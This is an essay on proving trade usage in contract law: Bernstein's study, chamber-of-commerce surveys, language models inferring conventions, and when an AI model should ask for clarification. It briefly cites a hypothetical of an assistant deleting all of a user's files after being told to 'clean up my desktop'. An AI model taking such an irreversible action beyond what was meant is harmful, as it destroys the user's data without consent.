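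Relying on digests could bias the study's results about evidence. Suppose one expert testifies that a carload of hay is ten tons, another says twelve, and the jury believes the first. The loser will probably not appeal, so the case will never reach a digest. Yet parties are most likely to hire experts for this kind of trial. The study may therefore underestimate how often experts testify about usage in American courts.

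Bernstein admits she cannot rule this out, but she gives two reasons to think the bias is limited. Only 13.4% of the appeals concerned usage alone, and about a third raised four or more issues, so the strength of the usage evidence was seldom the only reason a case was appealed.

Her other reason is that some appeals should be more likely to involve strong evidence. If a trial judge refuses to hear a party's evidence of usage, that party has more reason to appeal when the evidence is good enough to win a new trial. This argument is sound for disputes about whether to admit evidence, which make up most of her sample. It is a weaker response to the concern about trials with rival experts, because her sample includes none of those cases.

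She also searched a database of selected Illinois court filings from 1999 to 2010 for "usage of trade" and found 104 separate cases, 24 of them relevant. Two involved filling gaps, one in a written contract and one in a contract formed by the parties' conduct. In another, a party used custom to make a general clause more specific. The share of gap-filling cases, 8%, is close to the 9.9% in the main study, but with only 24 cases the true share could plausibly be from about 1% to 27%.

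The Illinois check also covers only the issues that parties raised, not the evidence they offered, so it can't confirm the finding that matters most for judicial error. A better test would take a random sample of trials from several courts, whether or not anyone appealed, and count the witnesses on each side. No study seems to have done this, or to have repeated Bernstein's count for cases after 2007. William Hoffman reached a similar conclusion about reinsurance disputes in 1997, but he too relied on published opinions.

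### Whether statistics would solve the problem

Lawmakers could require parties to prove how often merchants follow a practice. But Bernstein's hay example suggests that even good data could mislead a court. A court that saw deliveries of 80, 100 and 120 bales under 100-bale contracts might infer that the trade tolerates a difference of 20 bales either way, although the sellers may have been trusted partners who made up any shortage the following month.

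Delivery records covering several months could partly separate these explanations. If the trade allows a real tolerance, a seller who delivers 80 bales in May owes only the usual amount in June. If partners are evening out their deliveries, the seller should deliver 120 in June. The records would not show whether buyers were expected to be as patient with a seller who cut deliveries just after the price had jumped.

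Saidov (2022), in *Trade Usages in International Sales Law*, doubts that one can clearly distinguish norms for preserving a relationship from norms for ending it. He points out that norms about performance also matter in a lawsuit, because they help determine whether anyone is liable. This explains why a court would look at how hay merchants normally deliver, but in Bernstein's example the court must still decide whether a practice that depends on trust applies once the trust has gone.

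Courts would also need to know what the contracts said. A researcher who looked only at deliveries to computer makers might see variation in most transactions and wrongly conclude that firms treat fixed quantities as flexible, when many of the contracts expressly let the quantity vary. Correcting that mistake requires reading the contracts, which many firms keep confidential. Some contracts prohibit the parties from revealing that they do business together. Bernstein adds that firms may worry that asking rivals about their terms would break competition law.

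Practice in Germany and Austria suggests that courts can overcome some of these obstacles. According to *Handelsbrauch*, a leaflet from the Bavarian chamber of commerce IHK Aschaffenburg, German chambers survey firms about an alleged custom at the request of a court, but not of a litigant. The chamber pays for the survey, consults all affected sides of the trade and keeps individual answers confidential.

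*Erhebung zum Handelsbrauch* (2024) is a survey that the Austrian Federal Economic Chamber (WKÖ) conducted for a court in Graz. A haulage firm had claimed about €12,000 for thirteen deliveries, and its client wanted to deduct various charges. The chamber emailed 1,611 transport and logistics firms, and 261 replied. Of these, 159 did relevant work using pallets, but only 62 completed the questionnaire fully and clearly.

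| Alleged custom | Firms that said it existed, out of 62 |
|---|---|
| The haulier must send delivery papers within three days | 36 (58%) |
| The haulier pays a charge for each pallet it fails to exchange or return | 46 (74%) |
| The haulier pays a charge for not sending records of pallet exchanges | 30 (48%) |
| The haulier pays a charge if the client has to supply loading equipment that the haulier should have brought | 28 (45%) |

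The survey gave the court information that an employee's affidavit could not. Firms were divided on most of the alleged customs, though either litigant could probably have found a witness to call any of them standard. Firms were also asked whether the haulier had a duty, so the survey addressed the difference between an obligation and a favour. Bernstein had thought a survey on that point would be too expensive, but a chamber carried one out for a fairly small claim.

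She also expected merchants to be reluctant to take part, and the 16% response rate gives some support to that view. The chamber inferred that at least two-thirds of the trade recognised the pallet charge. With only 62 answers, however, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 63% to 85%, even if the firms that replied were typical. Only 29 of the 62 firms thought the charge was at least €25 a pallet. The survey also recorded what firms believed the custom was, without checking how often they had paid or collected the charge.

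Other surveys have asked simpler questions. When WKÖ asked jewellers to choose between the two parties to a consignment, 89% named the recipient of the goods. Another WKÖ survey (2017) addressed a dispute over whether scrap-steel prices customarily follow an index in absolute or relative terms. If the index rises from €200 to €220, a contract price of €300 becomes €320 under the absolute method and €330 under the relative one. A court can put a question like this to a whole trade much more easily than a question about when partners should forgive a late delivery.

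### Experts and merchant panels

Requiring expert witnesses would not necessarily produce a clearer answer. In *Barrow-Shaver v. Carrizo*, a Texas case from 2019, an oil company needed its partner's consent to transfer its rights under a drilling agreement. The partner asked for $5 million. According to *Texas Supreme Court Opines on Consent* (2019), a commentary on the case, one side's expert testified that charging for consent violated industry custom, while the other side's expert testified that custom placed no limit on refusing consent. The jury awarded $27.7 million to the company that had sought consent.

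The case shows how differently judges can treat the same evidence of custom, although it did not involve a sale of goods. Piazza, Abell and Jou (2019) explain in *Landmark Holding from Texas Supreme Court on Consents to Assign* that an appeals court had already overturned the award. A majority of the Texas Supreme Court upheld that decision because the contract plainly allowed the partner to withhold consent. In *Barrow-Shaver Resources Company v. Carrizo Oil & Gas, Inc*, Justice Guzman, joined by two colleagues, objected that the majority had rejected custom as an aid to interpretation and disregarded the jury's findings. The Texas Lawbook quotes another dissenter, Justice Jeffrey Boyd, who called the alleged custom "unlikely, if not implausible". He still thought the evidence raised a question for a jury and would have ordered a new trial.

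The legal standard for sales has not changed. In March 2024 a trial court in Brooklyn (New York Supreme Court, 2024) again quoted the Code's requirement that parties prove usage as fact. The dispute was over whether a customer approved invoices by entering them in its database.

Lawmakers could instead give more weight to trade codes, but these often record what a committee wanted merchants to do. Bernstein adds that many associations represent only buyers or only sellers and may write rules that favour their members. A judge would have to examine how each association made its rules before relying on them, and Bernstein doubts that courts are equipped to do this.

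A more modest reform would require at least one witness from outside the parties. In the Montana case, a dealer from another town could have said whether he warranted old combines. This rule would have changed the evidence in about two-thirds of the trials that ended in a finding of usage, and in ten of the twelve cases where a usage claim prevented summary judgment. Some parties would have found a suitable witness, and others would have dropped the claim. But the expense of an outside witness could prevent people with small claims from proving a real custom.

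Bernstein believes that with stricter proof, courts would still be unable to tell duties from favours. Merchant experts of the kind Llewellyn proposed might do better, because they know how their trade behaves when a relationship is going well and when it has failed. She does not reject them entirely, and mentions the option of letting firms choose to have their contracts read in context only if they also name expert arbitrators to decide what the usages are. The law could also require firms to specify the trade and place whose customs apply.

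Merchant experts can't find a shared custom where none exists, and they may not treat a real one as binding. In her 2018 talk, Bernstein says that even when the contract and trade rules were silent, the grain and cotton arbitrators treated a usage only as evidence of what a good rule might be, and accepted or rejected it largely on its business justification. She suspects that ordinary courts often do something similar, using testimony about custom to reach a commercially sensible result. This may be a reasonable way to decide a case, but it differs from the Code's theory that the court is discovering a term the parties had already agreed on.

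Saidov shares Bernstein's concern that courts recognise "phantom usages" on weak evidence, but he would keep trade usage in commercial law and set strict conditions for accepting one. He has no doubt that some usages exist. Bernstein wants researchers to show first that usages are widely known throughout the relevant market and that merchants want courts to enforce them. They therefore disagree mainly about what the law should do until someone produces that evidence.

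## What written text can tell a language model about a convention

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, can answer a question about trade custom in seconds, but it has only written evidence. It can't watch deliveries or question a dealer. The accuracy of its answer depends on how closely what people have written about a trade matches what merchants in that trade do.

Most of a language model's evidence about a convention comes from its training. Developers hide words in a huge body of text and adjust the model until it gives the missing words a high probability. *Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, 2026) gives the example of "have a nice ___", for which one OpenAI model gave "day" a probability of 47.7% and "weekend" 9.8%. To write a longer answer, the model picks a word, adds it to the text and repeats the process. It explains what "carload"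 means in the hay trade in the same way, so its answer depends heavily on how its training texts use the word.

Many models can also search the web or a company's database, or read files the user supplies. Documents found in a search may be newer and more specific than the training text, but they still contain only what somebody chose to write down. A user's contracts and emails are more direct evidence of the deal, but they show what one firm did, which may differ from trade practice and may include favours.

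### Four ways text can mislead

A written rule is often the clearest statement of a convention, but it records what a committee chose, which may differ from what merchants did. A language model that trained on the textile trade's Worth Street rules, or can search them, could state them accurately and still be wrong about what merchants did before the rules existed. That error would not matter for a sale under the rules, but it could matter for a sale between firms that had never adopted them.

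Text also tends to leave out what everyone takes for granted, which researchers call reporting bias. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) notes that "people murder" is more likely to appear in text than "people breathe". *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) explains that breathing is so obvious that people rarely need to mention it. The Code assumes that parties take trade usages for granted when they write a contract, so the best-established usages may appear least often in writing. Researchers have filled this gap for everyday common sense by compiling large collections of obvious facts. A trade would need its own collection, and the merchants around Amarillo, who could not name an unwritten usage without prompting, would have struggled to compile one.

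A language model's training text comes from many places and periods. The size of a 2x4, for example, once varied by region, and an old page may give one size without the place or date it applied to. A model can therefore repeat an answer that was once correct somewhere but is wrong for the deal in question.

Even an accurate record of a practice may not show whether merchants regard it as binding. A thousand emails might show horse sellers taking back lame animals without showing whether they did so as a favour or an obligation. Accounts of what happened when a seller refused would help a model tell the difference, but firms that settle such disputes privately leave little text about them.

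### A region that writes more than it trades

In an invented example, firms in one region make 30% of a trade's deals but write 60% of the text about it. They use "carload" to mean ten tons, while firms everywhere else use it to mean twelve, and the two groups never trade with each other. A model that always answers "ten tons" matches most of the text but is wrong for 70% of deals.

| How the model answers | Texts it agrees with | Deals it gets right |
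|---|---|---|
| Always ten tons | 60% | 30% |
| Always twelve tons | 40% | 70% |
| At random, in proportion to the text | 52% | 46% |
| According to where the deal takes place | 100% | 100% |

Collecting more text of the same kind would not help, because 60% of it would still come from the region. The region produces three and a half times as much text per deal as the rest of the trade. A researcher could correct for this by counting each document from the region as half a document and each of the others as one and three-quarters. But that requires knowing each region's share of the trade, which may not be in the documents.

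The carload example is hypothetical, but the mechanism is plausible. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) points out that training a model to produce the most likely continuation favours dominant patterns of language. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), a survey of research on variety in model output, reports that models disproportionately depict majority populations when a prompt leaves the details open. In the carload example, the group that dominates the text is a minority of the trade.

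The right correction also depends on how the rest of the trade is divided. Suppose the other 70% of deals were split equally among seven regions, each with its own meaning. Ten tons would be the best single guess because it is the most common meaning, but it would still be wrong for 70% of deals. The only way to do better would be to find out where the deal was taking place.

### Asking a model what a contract means

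*Generative Interpretation* (2023), by the law professors Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman, argues that judges could use a language model to interpret contracts much as they use a dictionary, cheaply and with more attention to context. In one of its cases, which arose from Hurricane Katrina, a court had to decide whether the word "flood" in an insurance policy covered man-made floods. Models represent words as lists of numbers, and Arbel and Hoffman used these to measure how close various causes of flooding were to the policy's wording. The results mixed natural and man-made causes together, and they took this as support for the court's view that a flood can be man-made.

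A reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, called the method a big improvement on corpus linguistics, the study of how a phrase is used in a collection of texts. But Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025) argued in *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?* that the case for treating models as authorities on ordinary meaning rests on myths about how they work.

Grimmelmann and colleagues repeated the flood test with the same models and data but varied two technical settings, using alternatives they considered reasonable. The four combinations produced four different results, and changing both settings reversed the original finding.

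They also returned to another of Arbel and Hoffman's cases, a prenuptial agreement in which millions of dollars depended on when a spouse had filed for divorce. The wife had filed, withdrawn the petition and filed again several years later. The original model had favoured the second filing by more than 100 to 1, but a later OpenAI model favoured the first by more than 2 to 1. The later model's answer also changed with the phrasing. In "the ___ filing", it was twice as likely to produce "first" as "second", but in "the date of the ___ filing", it was five times as likely to produce "second". When the researchers offered the two dates as options A and B, GPT-3.5 gave option A a probability of 91%, whichever date it was.

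Most of these tests used models that are now several generations old. GPT-4 seemed less sensitive to the order of the options, but one version's chance of immediately choosing the second filing rose from 18% to 49% when the researchers swapped the spouses' names. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama and colleagues (2025) also found that the format of a question could change a model's reading of a legal text. The models' answers correlated only weakly to moderately with people's.

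Rewording changes a model's answers to some legal questions more than others. The legal scholar Jonathan Choi tested GPT-4.1 on 2,000 rephrasings of each of five hard legal questions. Arbel and Hoffman later calculated from his figures that its verdict would have changed in at most 3% of rephrasings for two of the questions, in 2–9% for a third, and in 28–52% for the other two. Wording may therefore matter most when a question is close, and close questions are the most likely to go to court.

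### Predicting a hidden term

The critics also objected that nobody could check a model's interpretations, because there is "no accessible source of ground truth for legal meaning". In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) responded by creating questions with known answers. They removed a negotiated clause from each of three signed contracts. They then described a dispute that the clause would have settled and asked people and models to choose what the clause had said from four options.

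| Who answered | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% |
| 465 members of the public | 55% |
| 48 lawyers and judges | 59% |
| Six models, with the rest of the contract | 88% |
| Models, with only the contract's title | 68% |

The last result is the most relevant to conventions. Without the contract, the models relied mainly on general knowledge of similar deals, and they still did far better than chance. They were just as accurate as before on a lawyer's fee agreement and a bottle supply contract, but their accuracy fell almost to chance on a touring rapper's contract with a talent agency, which had less common terms. Arbel and Hoffman estimate that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about deals and a third from the wording of the particular contract.

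Knowing a convention can also mislead a reader. In the bottle dispute, the buyer forecast a large order, then refused the bottles after the manufacturer had made them. The missing clause let the manufacturer charge for stock it held because of a forecast. Hoffman reports in *Contract MadLibs* that 37.5% of the lawyers chose the right answer, compared with 61.6% of the public. Most of the lawyers who got it wrong thought the buyer owed money only for signed purchase orders, which they believed was the industry's usual rule.

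Arbel and Hoffman then hid one clause in each of 119 commercial contracts, almost all filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission in 2025 and 2026. The six models recovered 87% of the clauses. Two of the models had published training cutoff dates, and they did equally well on the 112 contracts filed after those dates, so they had not simply memorised the contracts. Accuracy was 98% for promissory notes, which tend to follow standard templates, but 61% for indemnification provisions, which firms negotiate more heavily.

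The models were right 93.6% of the time when the hidden clause matched the usual market or legal term, and 59.8% of the time when it reversed that term. Arbel and Hoffman call this comparison only suggestive because they used a model to decide which clauses were usual. Judging by these figures, about 22 of the 119 clauses reversed the usual term. If half the clauses in a set of disputes did so, the models' expected accuracy would fall to about 77%. Arbel and Hoffman point out that 59.8% is still better than any group of people achieved. But the people answered questions about three other contracts, and the lawyers among them scored almost as high.

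In another test, the researchers rewrote the three original contracts to favour the opposite side, and the models' accuracy fell from 88% to 60%. The 60% figure is hard to interpret because it is unclear which answer counted as correct. Hoffman describes the models' changed predictions as incorrect, which suggests that the original answer still counted as correct. If so, the models still gave the original answer 60% of the time after the rewrite.

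Agreement among models is also weaker evidence than it looks. All six models gave wrong answers on the same five contracts, each of which reversed a usual term, and on two of the five they all chose the same wrong answer. The models may have learned the custom from the same sources, so a second model may only repeat the first one's mistake.

Every correct answer in these experiments was something the parties had written down. The results are good evidence that models know the standard written terms of common contracts, but do not show whether a model can identify an unwritten custom such as price protection on Oahu. Arbel and Hoffman doubt that their method suits such cases. One of their examples is a carpeting subcontractor who was new to Hawaii and did not know the local trade usage. They warn that a model working from the text could miss the social context and get the answer wrong.

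### Telling a rule from a habit

An experiment with artificial rules comes closer to the problem of distinguishing duties from favours. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) added a model to a small community of models answering difficult exam questions. The established members followed a hidden rule, such as replacing "because" with the invented word "brimble". If the newcomer broke the rule, the others replied only "No response." If it followed the rule, they shared their reasoning, which helped it answer more questions correctly. The researchers made up 48 rules so that the models could not have learned them in training.

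A newcomer that had only a record of earlier exchanges rarely worked out the rule, even when the researchers used a leading model. It did much better when they added a step in which a model studied the other members' messages and edited the newcomer's reply to match. The researchers then gave individual members habits that the group did not enforce. The newcomer copied these too, and the systems that were best at following the rule also copied the most habits. In one case the rule was to include a certain symbol, but the system's written description of it also included a second symbol and the words "side" and "velmish", which were only individual members' habits.

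Drawing the system's attention to the refusals reduced this copying but did not stop it. The researchers also made the habits burdensome by limiting replies to 200 words and having some members do things like write a sonnet before answering. The best-performing model could have ignored the sonnets and followed the rule, but its accuracy and its rate of following the rule both fell by more than half. Children in comparable studies copy fewer unnecessary actions when copying is burdensome.

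The newcomer had better evidence than a model usually gets from writing about a trade. Every established member followed the rule, habits were particular to individuals, and breaking the rule brought an immediate penalty. A favour that most merchants grant would be harder to distinguish from a duty, because it would be widespread too. But the experiment is only an analogy, since its rules were arbitrary, the newcomer was a small model, and no trading took place.

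Models are better at finding knowledge that people do not write down if they have records of what people did. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, had models describe experts' unstated know-how. Descriptions that drew on the experts' behaviour worked better than the experts' own explanations, improving decisions and helping to narrow the gap between novices and experts. This is encouraging for the view that custom is partly a skill that merchants can exercise but not explain. A model might be able to describe how cotton merchants judge a bale if it had thousands of their decisions. But even a good description of how merchants decide would not show which of their practices they want a court to enforce.

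### Disagreement within a trade

Asking a model what a trade term means can hide the fact that the term may have no single meaning in the trade. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) discusses Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge who asked ChatGPT about the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". His approach assumed that there was one correct answer and that a capable model could supply it. Critics have mostly attacked the second assumption, but the first would have been wrong for hay bales and carloads.

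A model may give a reasonable average answer without showing how much people disagree. In another part of Choi's study, people and models judged the ordinary meaning of disputed words, such as whether a taco is a sandwich. Arbel and Hoffman calculate that GPT-4.1's answers differed from the average human answer by 19.7 percentage points, compared with 21 to 23 points for a typical person. In their own experiment, the models' answers varied less than people's did. This consistency is useful when a contract has one correct answer, but misleading when a trade is divided, as the haulage firms in the Graz survey were.

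Researchers could try to recover the disagreement by telling a model to answer as different kinds of people. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) tested this approach on five models, using various demographic groups. Two of the models gave answers that were further from the groups' real opinions than a random baseline. The models' self-descriptions were also less varied when they answered as Middle Eastern or Hispanic people than as members of other ethnic groups. These groups are much larger and more widely described than hay dealers in one county, but the experiment did not cover trades, so it can't show how well a model would imitate a dealer.

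### Could a model supply the missing frequencies?

Courts rarely have figures on how often merchants follow an alleged custom. A model can easily produce a percentage, but the percentage may measure something else. In the prenuptial case, the original model gave "second" a probability of 94.72%. Grimmelmann and colleagues explain that this was only the chance of that word filling the blank in a particular sentence. It was not the share of English speakers who would read the agreement that way. Similarly, if a model gives an 87% probability that a forecast binds a buyer of bottles, that does not mean 87% of bottle buyers treat forecasts as binding.

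A language model could measure how often a term actually appears by reading a large set of contracts and counting those that contain it. A court could check the count and would know how many contracts the model had read and where they came from. This would cost much less than paying lawyers to read them. Public filings come mostly from large companies, though, so a count based on them would be weak evidence of what small dealers do. The count would also miss practices that firms leave unwritten. If parties mostly write down what isn't obvious, as Arbel and Hoffman suggest, a term that appears in few contracts could be either rare in practice or so well accepted that most parties don't bother to include it.

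Invoices and delivery records would be closer to the evidence the Code calls for, and a model could match thousands of deliveries to their contracts. But the court would first have to get the records from the firms, and even complete records might not show whether a firm did something because it had to or as a favour.

Models could also stand in for merchants in a survey. Arbel and Hoffman cite work by Johannes Kruse, who used models to accurately simulate the answers of 2,835 people to questions about ordinary meaning. Simulating a specialised trade is a different task, because far fewer English speakers know what hauliers owe for a missing pallet than know what a sandwich is. Researchers could test whether models can do it by having them predict the results of trade surveys by the German and Austrian chambers of commerce before the chambers publish them. In the Graz case, a useful model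 would have had to predict which charges most firms recognised and which divided them.

Until someone runs such tests, a model's statement about custom is better as a lead than as proof. A lawyer could use it to find trade rules, similar contracts or a possible witness, and then rely on those. Arbel and Hoffman would go further and let each side submit a model's reading of the contract as evidence, provided it disclosed the model, version, prompt and settings. The other side could then run its own query, which would reveal answers that change with the prompt's wording but would be less likely to reveal mistakes that all the models share.

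They also suggest that firms name a model in the contract, in what they call a choice-of-model clause. Before signing, both sides could run the contract through that model to see how it would fill each gap. If it described the custom wrongly, they could correct it while they still had a reason to agree. This could also reduce specification costs, because the output would show what the contract had left open. Kraus and Walt's defence of trade usage depends on those costs being high, so reducing them would weaken it. Firms that do not know which of their words are trade terms might benefit most.

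Widespread use of the same models could eventually change the customs themselves. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) warns that systems shared around the world may prevent local variation from developing. If enough dealers outside the region in the carload example accepted the model's answer and began to ship ten tons, the answer would become correct. Written rules may have similarly made the textile trade more uniform, although the merchants who wrote those rules chose them knowingly.

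## What an AI assistant should do with a convention it has inferred

Suppose a hay dealer in New York tells an AI assistant to order 50 carloads of No. 1 timothy from a supplier in Michigan. The instruction is underspecified because a carload could be ten tons or twelve, and the dealer cares which. The assistant infers from what it has read about the trade that twelve is usual. It can follow that convention and order 600 tons, keep to the dealer's words and any written house rules (such as a purchasing manual that defines a carload), or ask the dealer.

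### The case for each policy

An assistant that follows the convention spares the dealer from spelling everything out, which is the benefit that Kraus and Walt claim for trade usage. People also have expectations that they would never think to mention. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's account of how it wants its Claude models to behave, calls these "background desiderata". For example, a programmer who wants a bug fixed probably doesn't want the assistant to switch to another programming language. An assistant that asked about every such expectation would be more trouble than it was worth.

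Models already meet many requirements that prompts leave unstated. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) compared how models performed with and without a requirement stated in the prompt. When requirements were unstated, the models met 41.1% of them almost every time. For requirements taken from developers' existing prompts, the figure was 65.2%, so much of what developers write in prompts may be unnecessary. Stronger models met more of the unstated requirements, so current models probably do better than those tested, which date from early 2025 or before.

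The same experiments also support following written instructions. On average, models did 22.6% worse when the prompt left a requirement out. A model could guess an unstated requirement in one prompt and miss it in another. When developers updated a model, performance fell almost twice as much on unstated requirements as on stated ones. If a dealer's manual defines a carload as twelve tons, a newer model is more likely to produce the same order next year, and anyone in the firm can check whether the assistant followed the manual.

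House rules serve the same purpose as the grain association's trade rules, since a firm writes them once and uses them many times. Without them, following the literal wording often doesn't settle what to do. A judge who is not persuaded that a carload means twelve tons can rule against the party who had to prove it, but an assistant has to order some quantity. If it writes "50 carloads", it leaves the supplier to decide what that means.

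A dealer who asks can find out how much hay to buy without knowing what the trade does, so asking can work even where the trade has no settled custom. Asking is most valuable before an irreversible action. OpenAI (2025) gave the example of an assistant that deletes all the files after a user says "clean up my desktop." The example comes from a since-replaced version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's equivalent of Anthropic's constitution.

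### When a question is worth its cost

A simple rule is that the assistant should ask the user when p × L > c, where p is the chance that the convention is wrong for this user, L is the loss if it is, and c is the burden of asking, including the user's time and any harm from the delay.

In an invented example, asking the dealer costs $20:

| Chance that the convention is right | Loss if it is wrong | Expected loss from proceeding | Cheaper choice |
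|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $100 | $10 | Proceed |
| 90% | $500 | $50 | Ask |
| 60% | $100 | $40 | Ask |

At 90% accuracy, asking becomes worthwhile once the loss exceeds $200, and at 60%, once it exceeds $50. An assistant that is 90% confident but right only 60% of the time would proceed when the loss is $100, which would cost the dealer $20 more on average than asking.

A gap of that size is plausible for users with unusual practices. The models in Arbel and Hoffman's contract experiment were far less accurate when a hidden clause reversed the usual term. An assistant's average record could therefore greatly overstate its reliability for a dealer who does things differently.

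The rule assumes that a question always produces the right answer. If asking would prevent only half of the errors, because the dealer sometimes misunderstands the question or doesn't know the answer, its value falls by half. In the 60% case, the expected saving would be $20, exactly the cost of asking.

One answer can also apply to many orders. Suppose the dealer will place ten such orders, and the convention is either right for all of them or wrong for all of them. If the assistant's inference has a 90% chance of being right and each wrong order loses $100, proceeding without asking costs an average of $100 over the ten orders. Asking one $20 question at the start would avoid that loss, and the assistant could then save the answer as a house rule.

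Showing the dealer a draft of the order is often cheaper than asking a separate question. The assistant can write "50 carloads of 12 tons each, 600 tons in total" and let the dealer check it before the order is sent. If reading the draft costs $2 of the dealer's time and catches 80% of errors, the expected cost at 90% accuracy and a $100 loss is $4, compared with $10 for sending the order unchecked. At 60% accuracy and a $500 loss, the draft would cost $42 on average, so a direct question would be better.

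### Whether models notice the gap

An assistant can apply the rule only if it recognises that the instruction leaves something open. Some gaps are obvious because a required detail is missing. *Benchmarking Failures in Tool-Augmented Language Models* (2025) built one set of test questions by removing a necessary detail from ordinary requests, producing 599 incomplete ones. "What is the weather in Pittsburgh?" became "What is the weather?", which lacks the location a weather program needs. A trade term usually leaves no such blank, so the assistant can fill in 600 tons and complete the order without any sign of a problem.

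An assistant might look for hidden gaps by drafting several answers and checking whether they differ. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) tested this by having models write ten programs for each of a set of short coding tasks with incomplete descriptions. On average, the programs were 2.79 times as inconsistent as those written from complete descriptions. But on 50.3% to 73.0% of the incomplete tasks, depending on the model and the test, all ten programs did the same thing, so an assistant that asked only when its drafts differed would have asked nothing about at least half of them.

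That would be harmless if the shared interpretation were the one the user intended, but the models often missed the intended interpretation even with 25 attempts. A model that answers "twelve tons" ten times out of ten has a settled answer, but the dealer may still mean ten tons.

Other research supports the same conclusion. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) reviews earlier experiments in which models showed little uncertainty about underspecified sentences. It also describes an experiment in which coding agents fixed more software problems after receiving the missing information, but had difficulty recognizing ambiguous instructions. *ClarEval* (2026), a test of how coding agents handle ambiguous instructions, found that they consistently failed on ambiguous terminology. Ambiguous terminology is the problem in these experiments most similar to interpreting "carload" or "first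 quality".

### What asking achieves and what it costs

The benefit of asking depends on what information is missing. *AM-Bench* (2026) estimated how much better AI agents would do if they received the information they asked for, using complete versions of the tasks for comparison. The last column below applies the rule for asking to these estimates, again with an invented cost of $20.

| What the instruction left unclear | Estimated gain from clarification | Loss above which a $20 question pays |
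|---|---|---|
| The goal | 15.3 percentage points more success | $131 |
| The context | 8.1 percentage points more success | $247 |
| The constraints | 4.5 percentage points more compliance | $444 |

Many conventions are unspoken limits on how to do a job, so the figure for constraints may be the most relevant, though it is also the least encouraging. Agents may not think to ask about a limit, or may break it even after being told, so asking may not help much. But breaking a constraint can do much more harm than leaving a task unfinished.

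Clarification can also save work. When the context was ambiguous, it reduced the text that agents processed by an estimated 7,700 tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write). But when the goal was missing, clarification increased the total by an estimated 17,800 tokens, probably because agents that knew the goal went on to finish the job.

Asking more questions does not reliably improve the result. *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that coding agents' performance often levelled off or declined as they asked more, while the burden on users grew. The researchers trained a model to favour questions that were relevant to the task and that the user could answer. It matched GPT-5's result while asking an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. *ClarEval* also found it inefficient for agents to ask questions one at a time instead of anticipating several needs and raising them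 together.

*CONTRA* (2026) describes a method in which a coding agent asks a question only if the answer would change the program. An older method, ClarifyGPT, relied on disagreement among sample programs and led to many unnecessary questions. With the newer method, each of four coding agents was better at asking the necessary questions while avoiding others than it was with the alternatives. The same test applies to an assistant buying hay. If the dealer has already said that the order must total 600 tons, the size of a carload doesn't affect how much the assistant should buy.

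These experiments provide little evidence of how much a question burdens a real person. *Asking What Matters* used a simulated user, which is never busy or irritated. In *SWE-Clar* (2026), which gives nine coding agents the same 100 tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna plays the client and is also one of the nine. A simulated client may share the agent's assumptions about what can be left unstated, especially if both are the same model. The experiments also mostly concern software, where a test can show whether the program works. Nobody seems to have run a comparable experiment on trade customs.

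### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models to do

Both companies combine the three policies. Askell and colleagues want Claude to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Offering only one word to someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may be too literal, since they may want several to choose from. Changing an essay's content when the user asked for better flow is probably too liberal. Claude should choose the most plausible interpretation without assuming too much about what the user "really" wants, and ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous.

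Claude should give considerable weight to the house rules of a company that builds a product on it, even when the company doesn't explain them. If an airline tells Claude not to discuss current weather, for instance, Claude should comply, much as a new employee would assume that the airline didn't want to seem to be predicting delays. The more harm an instruction could do, the less benefit of the doubt Claude should give it.

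Anthropic generally prefers good judgment to strict rules, but Askell and colleagues accept that rules make more sense when errors would be so serious that predictability is essential, when individual judgment may be unreliable, or when the lack of firm commitments would invite manipulation. Bernstein and other formalists argue that business contracts meet much the same conditions. The risk of manipulation is usually absent when an assistant serves one person, since a dealer who wants hay has little reason to manipulate the assistant ordering it.

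OpenAI published the current version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgment where instructions are silent. A new subsection covers how conversations, memories and other context should affect a model's understanding of what someone wants, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Under the revision, models should also follow relevant social and professional norms. This resembles the Code's policy on trade usage, and the model has the same problem of finding out what the norm is.

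The Spec also warns that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). When a request is ambiguous, the model should try to cover the possible meanings, and seek clarification or offer a safer alternative as needed. Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. An inferred trade custom is often a difficult case, because the assistant may have a plausible answer and no sign that the user would disagree.

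Both companies' passages on clarification let the model judge when a question is worth asking. Both also acknowledge that their models do not always behave as the documents describe, so the guidance is better evidence of what developers want than of what an assistant will do.

### How far the contract analogy goes

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compared instructions to contracts before these documents were written, in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018). They start from the gap between the reward function designers use to score an AI system's behaviour and what the people affected value. Contracts are similarly incomplete. They usually don't, and perhaps never can, specify what the parties should do in every situation. People manage anyway because an outside structure, including law and shared norms, supports the contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose building AI that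 can connect incomplete instructions to this structure as people do.

The analogy explains well why better-written instructions will never remove every gap. It is a weaker guide to how an assistant should fill one, because an assistant usually works for one person and can ask them what they meant before it acts. A court has to decide after the deal has gone wrong, when each side knows which meaning favors it.

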